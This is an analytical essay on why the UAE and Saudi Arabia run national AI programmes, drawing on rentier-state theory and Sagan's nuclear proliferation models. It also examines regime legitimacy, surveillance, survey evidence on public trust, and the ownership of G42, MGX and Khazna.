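# AI projects of the Gulf monarchies: regime legitimacy, economic diversification and bargaining over chips

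## The Gulf monarchies, oil income and three explanations of national technology programmes

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are hereditary monarchies on the Arabian Peninsula whose governments depend largely on oil revenue. Both also run national artificial intelligence (AI) programmes. The UAE adopted an AI strategy and appointed the world's first AI minister in 2017, and Saudi Arabia created a state authority for data and AI in 2019. The programmes include state-backed companies (G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Riyadh), a graduate university for AI in Abu Dhabi, the Emirati Falcon family of language models, and very large data centres. *We Will Export Data Instead of Oil* (Zalayat, 2026) reports that the two countries plan to buy hundreds of thousands of the most advanced AI chips, a number that only the United States and China have so far.

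Much of the money comes from sovereign wealth funds, state-owned investment funds whose spending a handful of princes control. *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026) cites estimates that the funds of all the Gulf monarchies together manage more than $5 trillion, most of it saved from oil and gas.

### Who rules in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates that united in 1971 and 1972, each under its own ruling family. The constitution gives each emirate the oil in its territory, and nearly all of the oil is in Abu Dhabi. The seven rulers elect a president from among themselves and have always chosen the ruler of Abu Dhabi, who since 2022 has been Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan. The Federal National Council has 40 members and can only advise. The rulers appoint half of the members, and a restricted body of voters elects the other half.

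Mohamed bin Zayed governs through close relatives. His brother Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser, matters most for AI. He founded G42 in 2018 and, according to Zalayat, oversees both the country's AI development and its intelligence apparatus. Another brother, Mansour, chairs Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi wealth fund that set up the AI investor MGX with G42. The president's eldest son, Khaled, has been crown prince of Abu Dhabi since 2023. Tahnoon can therefore turn to his own family when G42 needs capital, land or electricity.

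Saudi Arabia has a single ruling family, the Al Saud, and no elected national body. The Basic Law of 1992 reserves the throne for male descendants of the kingdom's founder, and the king appoints every member of the Consultative Assembly. For decades senior princes divided the state among themselves, each with his own ministry or armed force, and kings ruled by keeping the balance between them. King Salman, who came to the throne in 2015, broke with that arrangement in favour of his son Mohammed bin Salman, crown prince since 2017 and prime minister since 2022. Hürriyet Daily News' *Saudi Arabia approves $371 billion budget for 2027* (2026) reports that the crown prince chaired the cabinet meeting that approved the budget. He also chairs the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the wealth fund that set up Humain.

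Power therefore rests with a group of brothers in Abu Dhabi and with one man in Riyadh. Alexander argues that this concentration let both countries move into AI quickly, and contrasts them with Kuwait, which has similar resources but had no national AI strategy until 2024. He also warns that when a few royals and officials decide everything, their misjudgements can waste capital on unproductive projects, and policy can reverse suddenly.

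### The rentier state

Economists use "rent" for income that comes from owning something scarce rather than from work or production. The Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy applied the idea to oil states in 1970, and Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the standard version in *The Rentier State* (1987). Beblawi defined a rentier state by four conditions: rent dominates the economy, it comes from abroad, only a small part of the population helps generate it while the rest distribute or spend it, and the government is its main recipient. Luciani distinguished "production states", which rely on taxing a domestic economy, from "allocation states", which get more than 40 per cent of their revenue from oil or other foreign sources and whose main function is to distribute it.

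The political argument is that a government can ask for loyalty when it pays its people instead of taxing them. Taxpayers have to be persuaded that they get something for their money, and historically they have demanded a say in government in return. Citizens who are paid but unhappy with their share do better to seek favour with those who distribute the money than to organise for a change in the rules. In the Gulf, the payments are public-sector jobs, cheap electricity, water and fuel, and free services. They give the rulers performance legitimacy, meaning that people accept unelected rulers because they deliver prosperity and order. Savings and borrowing can cover a brief fall in the oil price, but a long one would force rulers to cut benefits or raise taxes, and either step invites citizens to ask what they are getting in exchange for not demanding a say in government.

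Saudi Arabia has already taken some of both steps. It is the world's top oil exporter (Reuters, *Saudi Arabia forecasts deficit of $44 billion in 2026 budget*, 2025), and since 2016 it has followed Vision 2030, Mohammed bin Salman's plan for economic diversification (a lasting fall in the share of output, exports and state revenue that depends on oil and gas). Non-oil revenue covered 17 per cent of state spending before the plan and now covers 36 per cent (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Saudi Arabia Eyes $1 Trillion in Investment Opportunities as Non-Oil Revenues Triple*, 2026). The government expects to spend 1.436 trillion riyals in 2026 and collect 1.191 trillion (Xinhua, *Saudi Arabia approves 2027 budget, projects narrower deficit*, 2026). If the 36 per cent refers to the same year, non-oil revenue is about 517 billion riyals, and oil still supplies roughly 57 per cent of state revenue. By Luciani's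 40 per cent threshold, the kingdom remains an allocation state.

The finance minister has instead pointed to the non-oil economy's share of output, now a record 57.7 per cent. That record is partly the result of a bad year for oil. 刘 (2026) reports in *沙特2027年预算出炉*, a Chinese account of the budget, that oil activity fell by 14.6 per cent up to the third quarter of 2026, while non-oil activity grew by 1.8 per cent. The share would therefore have risen even if the non-oil economy had not grown.

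The same account puts expected tax revenue for 2026 at 397 billion riyals, a third of the state's income. This is a problem for the 1987 version of the theory, because Saudi Arabia introduced a value-added tax in 2018 and tripled it to 15 per cent in 2020 without giving Saudis a vote in return. The bargain is still under strain. The state ran a deficit of about 4.9 per cent of GDP in 2026, and its 2027 budget cuts utility subsidies while financing costs rise by 31 per cent, according to MEED's *Saudi budget trims spending as debt costs climb* (2026).

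The UAE is under less financial pressure than Saudi Arabia. No single budget shows how much the country depends on oil, because each emirate keeps its own accounts alongside the federal ones, but Abu Dhabi's oil income supports far fewer citizens than Saudi Arabia's does. Before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the International Monetary Fund expected the UAE to run budget surpluses totalling $158 billion over five years. Alexander expects the Fund to revise that forecast up or down, depending largely on the price of oil. The UAE is the richer of the two states and was the first to invest in AI, so an immediate shortage of money cannot fully explain their AI programmes.

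Matthew Gray's revision of rentier theory fits a state in that position better. In *A Theory of “Late Rentierism” in the Arab States of the Gulf* (2011), Gray broadly accepts the theory but argues that it had not kept up with two decades of change in places such as Dubai, Qatar and Abu Dhabi. The early theory described a passive government that collects and distributes rents. Gray's late rentier state plans decades ahead, opens itself to world trade while protecting favoured sectors, and owns companies that it runs for profit. It responds to what citizens want without letting them choose who governs. Late rentierism now dominates much of the research on Gulf states, according to the review *Rentier State Theory 50 years on* (2023).

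Gray later took up the "king's dilemma", the prediction that a monarch cannot modernise a country without losing power over it. He finds in *Political Economy Dynamics in the Arab Gulf States* that the Gulf regimes are nonetheless remarkably durable, partly because political and commercial elites profit from continuity. State-owned AI companies fit his description closely, but so would almost any other large state investment, such as airlines or aluminium. Late rentierism alone therefore cannot explain why these rulers chose AI.

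### Sagan's three models

Political scientists have debated the motives for nuclear weapons programmes longer than those for any other strategic technology programme. In the 1990s, most of them thought it obvious that states build the bomb when they face a serious military threat that they cannot meet in any other way. In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, Sagan (1996) called this the security model and presented two competing models.

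The security model assumes that no world authority can protect one state from another. When a rival acquires nuclear weapons, a strong state builds its own and a weak one looks for a nuclear ally. On this view, the weapons spread in a chain reaction from the United States to the Soviet Union, then to Britain, France and China, then to India and Pakistan. Sagan's main objection was that the evidence is unreliable, because leaders have every reason to claim that they acted for the nation's safety, and scholars tend to start from a decision and work backwards to the threat that "must" have caused it.

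In the domestic politics model, nuclear weapons programmes serve the interests of groups inside the state. Sagan named the nuclear energy establishment, parts of the armed forces, and politicians in countries where parties or the public favour the bomb. These groups can use foreign threats to press for what they already want. Sagan's leading case was India, which did not begin a crash programme or consistently seek a guarantee from another nuclear power after China tested a bomb in 1964, two years after defeating India in a war. Indian scientists and politicians quarrelled for a decade. When Indira Gandhi approved the test of 1974, she consulted a very small circle of advisers and scientists, and the defence minister reportedly learned of the final decision ten days beforehand. Her government was deeply unpopular before the test, and public support for her rose by a third in the month after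 it.

Sagan's remaining explanation, the norms model, concerns shared beliefs about what a proper modern state has and does. "Prestige model" is a fair short name, though a narrower one. Poor countries run loss-making national airlines for the same reason. France took its first decisions towards a bomb in 1954 and 1955, before the Suez crisis that is usually given as the cause, while West Germany, Italy and other states under the same Soviet threat built no bomb. Sagan traced the difference to French leaders' wish to restore their country's rank as a great power. Norms can also discourage nuclear weapons. By the 1990s the Non-Proliferation Treaty had made new nuclear states look like outlaws, and Ukraine gave up the more than 4,000 warheads that the Soviet Union had left on its soil, under economic pressure that the treaty made easier to apply.

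Sagan thought that each model explained some cases well and others badly. But *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* (2025) compares several cases and concludes that domestic politics and norms matter but are themselves shaped by security concerns, so neither can replace the security model. The objection also applies to the Gulf, where the ruler's hold on power and the country's safety from Iran are hard to separate.

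### From bombs to data centres

All three models apply to AI with some adjustment. On the security model, a Gulf state builds AI because it fears Iran or the loss of American protection. On the prestige model, it does so because advanced countries now have AI programmes, much as they once had airlines. Soliman (2026) points out in *AI, the Gulf, and the US* that all six Gulf monarchies have published national AI strategies. On the domestic model, AI helps the ruling family stay in power, for instance by replacing the oil income that pays for public jobs.

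The domestic model needs the most adjustment. Sagan described laboratories and air forces that lobby for their projects until a government gives in. In Abu Dhabi and Riyadh the rulers themselves drive the projects, so Indira Gandhi and her small circle are a closer parallel than the lobbying that preceded them. Much of Sagan's advice to outsiders was also about helping a programme's domestic opponents, but neither state has a parliament or free press in which such opponents could win the argument.

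A larger difficulty is that AI is a commercial product. A state that builds a warhead must have some political reason, because warheads earn nothing, but a government might build a data centre simply because it expects a profit. Counting profit as a domestic motive, because the money helps to sustain the rentier bargain, would make every sound investment by a ruler confirm the model. Better evidence would be behaviour that an investor seeking only profit would avoid, such as running a company at a loss to provide jobs for citizens, or putting a prince in charge when professional managers would run it better.

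AI capability also comes in degrees, whereas a country has either tested a nuclear weapon or it has not. No treaty marks the possession of AI as illegitimate. Outsiders therefore bargain with a Gulf state over terms and quantities rather than asking it to forgo AI.

### Why the United States has something to bargain with

Training and running the most capable AI models takes enormous computing power, or "compute", which comes from thousands of specialised chips working together in data centres. These centres use so much electricity that the industry measures their capacity in megawatts (MW) and gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt of capacity costs $10 billion to $20 billion or more, by Alexander's figures. The Gulf states have the money, land and electricity, but they do not make the chips. Nvidia, an American company, has a near-monopoly, with chip sales of more than $200 billion in 2025, and its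 main rival in advanced AI chips, AMD, is also American. US law lets the government refuse permission to export these chips. China offers a substitute, and Soliman thinks the Gulf states could pursue their ambitions with Chinese help if they had to, though by a longer and more complicated route.

The United States may get more in return for its chips if Gulf rulers want them for domestic reasons than if they want them out of fear of an enemy. A government that builds AI out of fear has little reason to accept limits unless somebody removes the danger, and refusing to sell it chips may only deepen the fear. A ruling family that wants income, jobs and a reputation for competence might well accept conditions, such as keeping Chinese equipment away from American chips, because a foreign supplier can help to provide what it wants.

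Sagan drew nearly the opposite lesson. He wrote that if a programme's causes lie inside a country, they are largely beyond the control of US policy, and that Washington should have "modest expectations" of its influence. A ruling family that sees AI as the key to staying in power may compromise on suppliers but not on control. But Sagan was writing about persuading states to give up a weapon, while the Gulf rulers are negotiating over a product that American companies are eager to sell them. The question is whether that difference is large enough to overturn his conclusion and make a state with domestic motives easier to bargain with, through chips and investment, than one motivated by fear.

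## How AI projects are meant to strengthen ruling families

AI projects such as data centres and automated licensing offices could plausibly help Gulf rulers stay in power in four ways. They may convince citizens that the state will still be able to pay them once oil income falls. They may give young nationals jobs, training and status. They may supply princes, officials and business families with posts and contracts that tie them to the ruler. They may also let the government serve people better while watching them more closely. Surveillance is a special case because it can keep people obedient even if they do not accept the ruler's right to rule.

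### The promise of income after oil

Emirati officials project that AI will add $91 billion to the economy by 2031, the last year of the national AI strategy. This is roughly a sixth of the country's current annual output. *The Future of AI in the GCC Post-NPM Landscape* (Albous, Alboloushi and Lacheret, 2025) compares how the governments of the UAE and Kuwait use AI, and argues that such optimism makes Emirati citizens more willing to share data and tolerate experiments. But its evidence comes from documents and interviews with officials and experts, not from citizens. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the technology industry, links the AI strategy to a longer plan to make the UAE the "best country in the world" by 2071.

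A promise of this kind can win political support before the projects earn any money, because people who expect their children to be better off have a reason to put up with subsidy cuts today. Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Leads Globally in Government Trust and Optimism for Future Generations* reports that 65 per cent of Saudi respondents expect the next generation to be better off, against 32 per cent worldwide. The figures come from an annual survey in 28 countries by the public relations firm Edelman, and only Nigeria matched the Saudi result. The question did not mention AI, so it is unclear how much of the optimism is due to AI. The promise also carries a risk for rulers who depend on performance legitimacy, because citizens can check whether a target for 2031 has been met, even if few of them will hold anyone to one for 2071.

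In *How Path Dependence Shapes Gulf Monarchies' High-Tech Strategies*, an article in the American Political Science Association's *MENA Politics* (2026), Tulane University political scientist Andrew Leber argues that whether the rulers can keep the promise depends heavily on what their states have already built. Path dependence means that early choices make some later choices easier and others almost impossible. For AI, Leber looks at electricity supply, skilled people and state-owned companies that can manage large projects.

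Leber describes four possible outcomes, from least to most ambitious. A state may simply adapt, using AI in its bureaucracy (including the repressive parts) and retraining its citizens. It may become a stakeholder that owns shares in foreign AI companies. It may subsidise foreign companies' data centres on its soil and promise them cheap electricity. Or it may reach "petrocompute", a term he takes from the Kuwaiti analyst Abdullah AlZabin, and sell AI applications and perhaps models of its own.

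Oil wealth alone does not determine which of these a state achieves. Kuwait is one of the richest Gulf monarchies per head, but it has little recent experience of building state companies, an overstretched power grid and schools that struggle to meet employers' needs. It therefore invests mostly in American firms that operate in the United States. Abu Dhabi already had successful state companies, the Gulf's only nuclear power plants and many foreign professionals, and Tahnoon bin Zayed had a long-standing personal interest in technology. Leber treats Saudi Arabia as an intermediate case. Humain relies heavily on past investments by Aramco, the national oil company, and the kingdom lacks a large pool of skilled workers. Leber warns that costly AI strategies that ignore such limits are more likely to enrich Western firms and consultants than to diversify Gulf economies.

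### Jobs, training and status for young nationals

Citizens can judge a job offer more easily than an economic forecast, which puts pressure on rulers to provide jobs. That pressure is greater in Saudi Arabia, where 63 per cent of citizens were under 30 at the 2022 census and the civil service cannot employ them all.

Since the 2025–26 school year, government schools in the UAE have taught AI as a subject from kindergarten to the final grade. Saudi Arabia introduced an AI curriculum across its school stages in the same year. A research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute (2025) ranks the UAE ahead of Saudi Arabia because it started early and has an AI university, MBZUAI. Saudi Arabia relies on mass programmes such as "One Million Saudis in AI". The UAE also expects to train all federal employees to use AI, according to News On AIR's *UAE to shift 50% of government services to AI within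 two years* (2026).

Enrolment figures show that the state offers training, but not that it leads to better careers for young citizens. In the UAE, foreigners meet much of the demand for AI workers. Middle East AI News' *UAE, Saudi Arabia leadership highlighted in Stanford AI Index* reports that only Luxembourg ranked above the UAE for net migration of AI professionals in 2025. MBZUAI's students come from 45 countries. Citizens make up little more than a tenth of the UAE's population, so AI employment can grow quickly without providing jobs for many of them. Data centres also need few staff once they are running.

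AI could even remove some of the public-sector jobs on which the rentier bargain depends. Dubai's government calculates that its digital services programme has saved 7.7 million hours of staff time, about a year's work for 4,000 people, and 725 million dirhams ($197 million) in staff costs. Albous and colleagues report that employees moved to frontline services. That works as long as frontline services need more people. If AI later handles those services too, the government will have to choose between cheaper administration and secure employment for citizens.

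Giving people status costs the state less than giving them jobs. A degree in AI marks its holder as part of a modern elite, as does the title of chief AI officer, a post that a 2024 plan required Dubai's government bodies to create. It is unknown whether this status makes young people more loyal.

### Posts, contracts and shifts of power in the family

Autocrats have more often lost power to insiders than to crowds, so a ruler has good reason to give relatives and officials a stake in the regime's survival. In Abu Dhabi and Dubai, senior royals hold many of the prominent AI posts. The president's brother Mansour leads the federal government's move to AI, according to The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI in two years* (2026). Dubai's crown prince, Hamdan bin Mohammed, runs a parallel programme for private companies, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin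 Mohammed launches new initiative to transition Dubai's private sector*. Tahnoon chairs G42, and the AI Now Institute finds that the company and its subsidiaries are involved in almost every use of AI in the country, from health care to civil defence.

The balance among these men is changing. Tahnoon used to run ADQ, an Abu Dhabi wealth fund. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi rolls $263B sovereign wealth fund ADQ into new investment vehicle* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the emirate folded ADQ into L'imad, a new fund under Crown Prince Khaled that plans to invest in technology and other sectors. L'Orient Today's *In Abu Dhabi, a new generation to lead a sovereign wealth fund* values the combined fund at $300 billion and interprets the transfer as a further boost to Khaled, the president's expected heir. According to Bloomberg Government's *Abu Dhabi Builds a New Deal Machine Around Its Crown Prince*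 (2026), Khaled is now in the best position to deliver the investment that Donald Trump sought on his 2025 visit.

The choice of chairman is more revealing than the merger itself, because it moved control of a large fund from the president's brother to his son. Abu Dhabi had several large funds and may simply have wanted fewer. A new field such as AI could make such transfers easier, because the president can create posts for some relatives while taking older ones from others. This is only an inference from who holds which post. A royal chairman is weak evidence that a particular project is political, because princes also chair many Emirati state bodies that have nothing to do with AI.

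Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs Humain. The Saudi Data and AI Authority, which promotes AI and writes the guidelines for it, answers to him as prime minister. An AI post in Saudi Arabia ties its holder to the crown prince and does nothing to balance one branch of the royal family against another.

### Better services and closer surveillance

Albous and colleagues give the most detailed account of how the UAE turned AI projects into working services. They analysed 62 public documents from 2018 to 2025 and held 39 interviews, 19 of them in the UAE. The Emirati AI minister can issue binding directives, and one federal office checks that ministries comply. An Emirati adviser told the researchers, "When the AI Office says 'connect', ministries ask 'by when', not 'why.'" Dubai also lets departments spend documented savings on new projects. In Kuwait, by contrast, the cabinet, parliament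 and two technology agencies could each block a project.

DubaiNow, a government app, combines more than 280 services from 44 public and private bodies. Its package for hiring domestic workers cut processing time from about 30 days to five and the cost per transaction by 400 dirhams ($109). The Happiness Meter collects feedback at 4,400 service points, and average satisfaction rose from 90 per cent in 2018 to 96 per cent in 2024. Albous and colleagues caution that the government has not made clear how it weights the responses. The shorter processing time is therefore better evidence of improved services than the satisfaction score, although both figures come from the government.

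In April 2026 the UAE cabinet set a goal of running half of all government sectors, services and operations on "agentic" AI within two years, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. Agentic systems carry out tasks and make decisions with little human involvement. The government will assess federal bodies on how quickly they adopt these systems, so officials have more reason to report fast progress than to report that a system makes bad decisions.

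The data that governments use to speed up permits can also help the police. Siegel (2026) argues in *AI and Digital Authoritarianism in MENA* that AI has moved surveillance in the Middle East and North Africa from known dissidents to whole populations. Governments link cameras, biometric records and online activity. Software then identifies people and lets officials search across places and times, so watching one more person takes little extra effort. Many citizens become cautious once they believe the state can recognise them, even if the police have never approached them. A "smart city" makes this surveillance easier because its cameras are already in place and the government can present them as modernisation.

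Siegel's main Emirati example is Abu Dhabi's police force, which works with the local company Presight on an "AI-Policing Suite" for predicting where trouble may occur. She argues that in states that define dissent as a threat to public order, the same tools can help prevent gatherings. Gulf governments do not own the large social media platforms, so their security services scan posts, ask companies to remove content and question users. Siegel also suggests that the Emirati models Falcon and Jais and the Saudi model ALLaM may let governments influence what chatbots say or refuse to say about sensitive subjects.

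Siegel offers limited evidence from the Gulf for her argument. She draws on the company's marketing material to describe what the Presight system does, and she warns that chatbots could be censored in the future. Her fullest example of AI surveillance in use comes from Iran, where cameras and facial recognition help the authorities punish women who do not wear the hijab. These tools have limits even there, as the government has still shut down the internet during serious unrest despite years of work on selective filtering. Siegel adds that activists also use AI, for instance to verify and translate evidence and to check official claims.

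The UAE's 2021 data protection law gives citizens little protection against the state, because Article 2 exempts government data and the government authorities that process personal data. Yet one Emirati interviewee told Albous and colleagues that citizens share their data readily because they assume the law covers them. Albous and colleagues also treat the law as binding on public bodies, and they write that agencies risk fines under it if they delay joining shared systems. The exemption contradicts the first claim and casts doubt on the second.

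### How Emiratis and Saudis see AI and their governments

Most people surveyed in the UAE and Saudi Arabia say they are willing to trust AI. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries through online panels between November 2024 and January 2025. In the UAE, 65 per cent were willing to trust AI and 68 per cent thought current safeguards sufficient, although 75 per cent were concerned about harmful outcomes. Only 41 per cent knew of any AI regulations or policies in the country, which means many of those who thought the safeguards sufficient could not have known what they were. In Saudi Arabia, 62 per cent were willing to trust AI, and 55 per cent believed that its benefits outweighed its risks.

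The Emirati summary calls its respondents "Emiratis", but KPMG's *97 percent of UAE residents now use AI* (2025) describes them as residents, and most UAE residents are foreigners. *Generative AI in Saudi Arabia* (AlDakheel, Alshehre and colleagues, 2026) surveyed only citizens. Of the 330 Saudis who took part between June and August 2025, 93 per cent used generative AI. Most reported limited technical knowledge, and many worried about privacy, misinformation and job losses. The results do not represent Saudis in general, because participants volunteered through an open link, two thirds had a bachelor's degree and over a quarter had studied information technology.

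The Week's *Why GCC countries saw sharp rise in AI optimism in 2025* (2026) credits governments with making their people more optimistic about AI, but the two PwC workforce surveys it compares cannot show that national strategies changed opinion. In the 2023 edition, 39 per cent of UAE respondents and 41 per cent of Saudis viewed AI favourably. In the 2025 edition, about 80 per cent of employees across the Middle East said that AI had improved their productivity. The first survey measured what people expected of AI and the second measured what they said it had done for them, and chatbots had spread across the world in the meantime.

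Reported trust in government is also high. Edelman's *Trust Barometer* (2026) interviewed about 1,200 people in each country online between 25 October and 16 November 2025. In Saudi Arabia, 89 per cent said they trusted the government to do what is right. The UAE scored 80 on the general trust index, up from 72 a year earlier.

MENA Tech's *UAE ranked first in the world in the Trusted Government Index* reports that Mohammed bin Rashid, the UAE's prime minister and ruler of Dubai, announced the result himself. Gulf Today's *UAE ranks first globally in government confidence index* (2026) also presented it as a verdict on the government. But the index averages trust in government, business, the media and non-governmental organisations, and the UAE shared first place with China. Saudi Arabia had the highest score for trust in government alone, at 89 per cent. Whatever the index measures, a ruler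 who uses it to advertise his own popularity is trying to legitimise his regime.

Edelman weights its samples in both countries by nationality. If the UAE sample mirrors the population, only about 130 of the 1,200 respondents were citizens. The margin of error for a group of that size would be around 11 percentage points, compared with less than four for the whole sample. Trust was also higher among richer respondents. In the UAE the trust index was 86 for the richest quarter and 66 for the poorest, and in Saudi Arabia it was 85 and 64.

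People in an autocracy may also hide their views from pollsters. In 2022 the Emirati newspaper *Al Roeya* dismissed most of its staff after reporting on public discontent over fuel prices. The AI Now Institute notes that a firm belonging to Mansour bin Zayed owned the paper. Residents who know of such cases have reason to give safe answers, and foreigners can also lose their right to stay. Edelman did not ask respondents in either country about their political leaning. None of these surveys measured whether AI projects had made anyone more willing to accept the rulers. Researchers could test that by telling a random half of a sample of citizens about a project, then asking the whole sample whether they support the government, using a method that conceals individual answers.

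### What would count against the claim

Every government wants growth, jobs and good services, and elected politicians hope voters will reward them for these. A new AI service is therefore as consistent with ordinary development policy as with the claim that rulers use AI to gain legitimacy. The two explanations differ on measures that would improve people's lives but weaken the ruler's control, such as publishing an AI system's failures or letting citizens challenge its decisions before an independent body. A government interested only in development would take such steps when the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. If the Gulf monarchies took them, and also awarded contracts and senior posts through open competition, the legitimacy claim would lose much of its support.

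Some evidence counts against parts of this explanation. If the main purpose were to employ young citizens, Abu Dhabi would hardly build an AI sector that relies so heavily on foreigners. Bahrain's monarchy also probably needs legitimacy more than Abu Dhabi's does, since it faced a mass uprising in 2011 and has far less money with which to satisfy its citizens. Yet Leber places Bahrain, with Oman, among the states that only adapt to AI. Lack of money could explain that, but it cannot explain the case of Kuwait, which is rich. All the ruling families want to keep power, so that wish alone cannot account for the differences between their programmes.

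Leber attributes Kuwait's modest AI programme to weak infrastructure and institutions, while Albous and colleagues blame the number of bodies that could block a decision. The emir suspended parliament in May 2024, three months before Albous and colleagues began their interviews, so Kuwait's progress since then can help test the two explanations. AI projects should now speed up if parliament was the main obstacle, but if they remain slow, Leber's explanation becomes more convincing. On either account, the wish to stay in power may explain why a ruler wants AI, but his state's capacities and institutions determine how much he can build.

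### Reform or "techwashing"

Critics use "techwashing" to mean using advanced technology to make a repressive state look progressive. The AI Now Institute argues that the UAE's security apparatus is central to its AI policy, and that restrictions on unions and free speech prevent workers and residents from contesting how the state uses the technology. Toukan (2025), in *The Gulf's AI Rise and the Risk of Entrenching Authoritarianism*, considers it too early to judge the Gulf's approach to AI governance, but warns that ethical guidelines without legal force can become a substitute for real limits. She thinks American partners are unlikely to press for more than guidelines, because their agreements require little beyond security for the chips.

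Those who see the UAE's AI programme as real reform can point to better services. Dubai residents, for example, now wait days for a permit that used to take a month. The UAE also issued 15 AI-specific documents and binding decrees between 2018 and early 2025, while Kuwait issued one. A government that wanted only a better image could have stopped at a strategy and a few pilot projects, which is roughly where Kuwait stands. This is a good answer to the charge that the programme is all show. It does not refute the claim that the programme is meant to legitimise the ruling families, because rulers who seek legitimacy through performance need results that people can feel.

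The dispute is therefore mostly about accountability. Albous and colleagues, whose study is the best evidence for reform, found that neither the Emirati nor the Kuwaiti strategy contains an enforceable mechanism for its ethical principles. They recommend that the UAE create an independent audit office that reports publicly to the Federal National Council every year, a register of high-risk government systems, and a right to an explanation and a remedy for people harmed by automated decisions. These measures would not make services much slower or more expensive, but they would give citizens a claim against the state that does not depend on a ruler's goodwill.

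## G42, MGX and the Abu Dhabi computing campus

Abu Dhabi invests oil money in the AI industry mainly through two companies, G42 and MGX. G42, a technology group, spends it on data centres and sells computing power and software. MGX, an investment company, buys shares in AI developers and data centre firms, most of them American. Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs both. The wealth fund Mubadala founded MGX with G42 and owns part of G42.

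### Who owns G42 and its subsidiaries

G42 is private and rarely discloses what investors pay for its shares, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*. It started in 2018 under Royal Group, Tahnoon's conglomerate. Mubadala took a stake in 2020 in exchange for two companies rather than cash: Injazat, which sold cloud and cybersecurity services, and Khazna, which ran data centres. Mubadala did not disclose the size of the stake at the time, according to Hit 96.7's *Abu Dhabi's Mubadala takes stake in local AI company G42*. The American private equity firm Silver Lake invested $800 million in 2021. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024, on condition that G42 give up Chinese equipment.

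It is hard to say whether G42 is a state company, because Mubadala invests on behalf of the emirate, but Royal Group is a private business whose owner also holds state office. The term "national champion" applies either way, since it covers any company that a government owns or favours and expects to build up an industry. American officials use it for G42 in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

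G42's main investors are represented on its board, whose members are listed in the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting*. Tahnoon chairs the board, which includes Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala, and Jassem Al Zaabi, the head of Abu Dhabi's finance department. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and Silver Lake's co-chief executive, Egon Durban, represent the American shareholders. Microsoft holds only a minority of the shares, but it plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE, ten times what it paid for its stake.

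Khazna is now G42's data centre builder. In 2022 G42 and the Emirati telecoms group e& merged their data centres into it. In 2025 e& sold its 40 per cent stake for $2.2 billion, according to DatacenterDynamics' *UAE telco e& to sell its stake in Khazna Data Centers*. That price values the whole company at $5.5 billion. G42 kept a majority, and Silver Lake and MGX, which G42 co-founded, became minority shareholders.

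G42 formed Core42, its cloud company, in 2023 by combining its cloud business with Injazat and a research unit. Khazna provides the building, electricity and cooling, while Core42 runs servers and sells access to them. Core42's main selling point to ministries is a "sovereign" cloud, which keeps government data in the UAE and under Emirati law. Presight, the company behind the Abu Dhabi police's "AI-Policing Suite", is another G42 subsidiary.

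### Where security, finance and technology meet

Tahnoon also chairs the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, the country's largest sovereign wealth fund at $1 trillion, according to Semafor. He heads Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which has regulated AI in the emirate since January 2024. Khaldoon Al Mubarak and Jassem Al Zaabi are members. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *UAE President issues a resolution reconstituting Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council* also lists G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, as a member when the president renewed the council in February 2025. Leaders of G42, the largest AI company in Abu Dhabi, therefore help write the rules that apply to it.

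Tahnoon leads a lender, a regulator and a security agency in Abu Dhabi. In most countries, the developer of a large data centre has to persuade the first two, and also the third if the chips are sensitive. Tahnoon can commit capital, settle the rules and give security guarantees to a foreign government in the same negotiation, which helps explain how G42 could agree to a campus larger than any previous one in the region and start building within months.

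Few people involved have both a reason to reject a bad project and the power to do so. When MGX bought into Khazna, for example, the same man chaired both MGX and G42, Khazna's majority owner. Silver Lake bought shares in the same transaction, which offers some reassurance about the price, but it was already an investor in G42.

The overlap also makes motives harder to identify. A data centre that Tahnoon approves may earn a return for the wealth funds, give the security services computing power and raise his own standing in the family. He does not have to rank these aims, and an outsider cannot tell from the decision alone which matters most. But his authority has limits. The president appoints the AI council, whose vice-chairman is Crown Prince Khaled, and Mubadala answers to Tahnoon's brother Mansour.

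### From vaccine trials to supercomputers

In its first years G42 sold AI to many industries. When Silver Lake (2021) announced its investment, the company's markets included health care, finance, oil and gas, utilities, education, aviation and sport. G42 first took on a large public role during the pandemic, when it supplied testing for Abu Dhabi's health department and worked with a Chinese state-owned drug company on a late-stage vaccine trial. In 2020 it also became the first company from the UAE to open an office in Israel, after the two countries established diplomatic relations.

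The swap with Mubadala brought G42 its first large data centres that year, and infrastructure then became its main business. Khazna had about twelve data centres at the time of the 2022 merger and thirty by 2025. The change suited Abu Dhabi because companies that build data centres compete on capital, land and electricity rather than mainly on skilled staff, who are scarce in the Gulf and whom a hospital software company needs. The worldwide rush into chatbots after 2022 raised the price that AI developers would pay for computing power.

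G42 built some of its largest early machines in the United States with Cerebras, a Californian company that makes AI chips the size of a dinner plate as an alternative to Nvidia's. Cerebras built the first of a series of supercomputers for G42 in California in 2023, and Dallas Innovates reported that another was close to launch in Texas when Microsoft bought a stake in G42. Machines in the United States needed no export licence, which the US Commerce Department must grant before a company ships controlled chips abroad. Cerebras came to depend on G42, and disclosed when it first applied to list its shares that G42 had provided 87 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2024.

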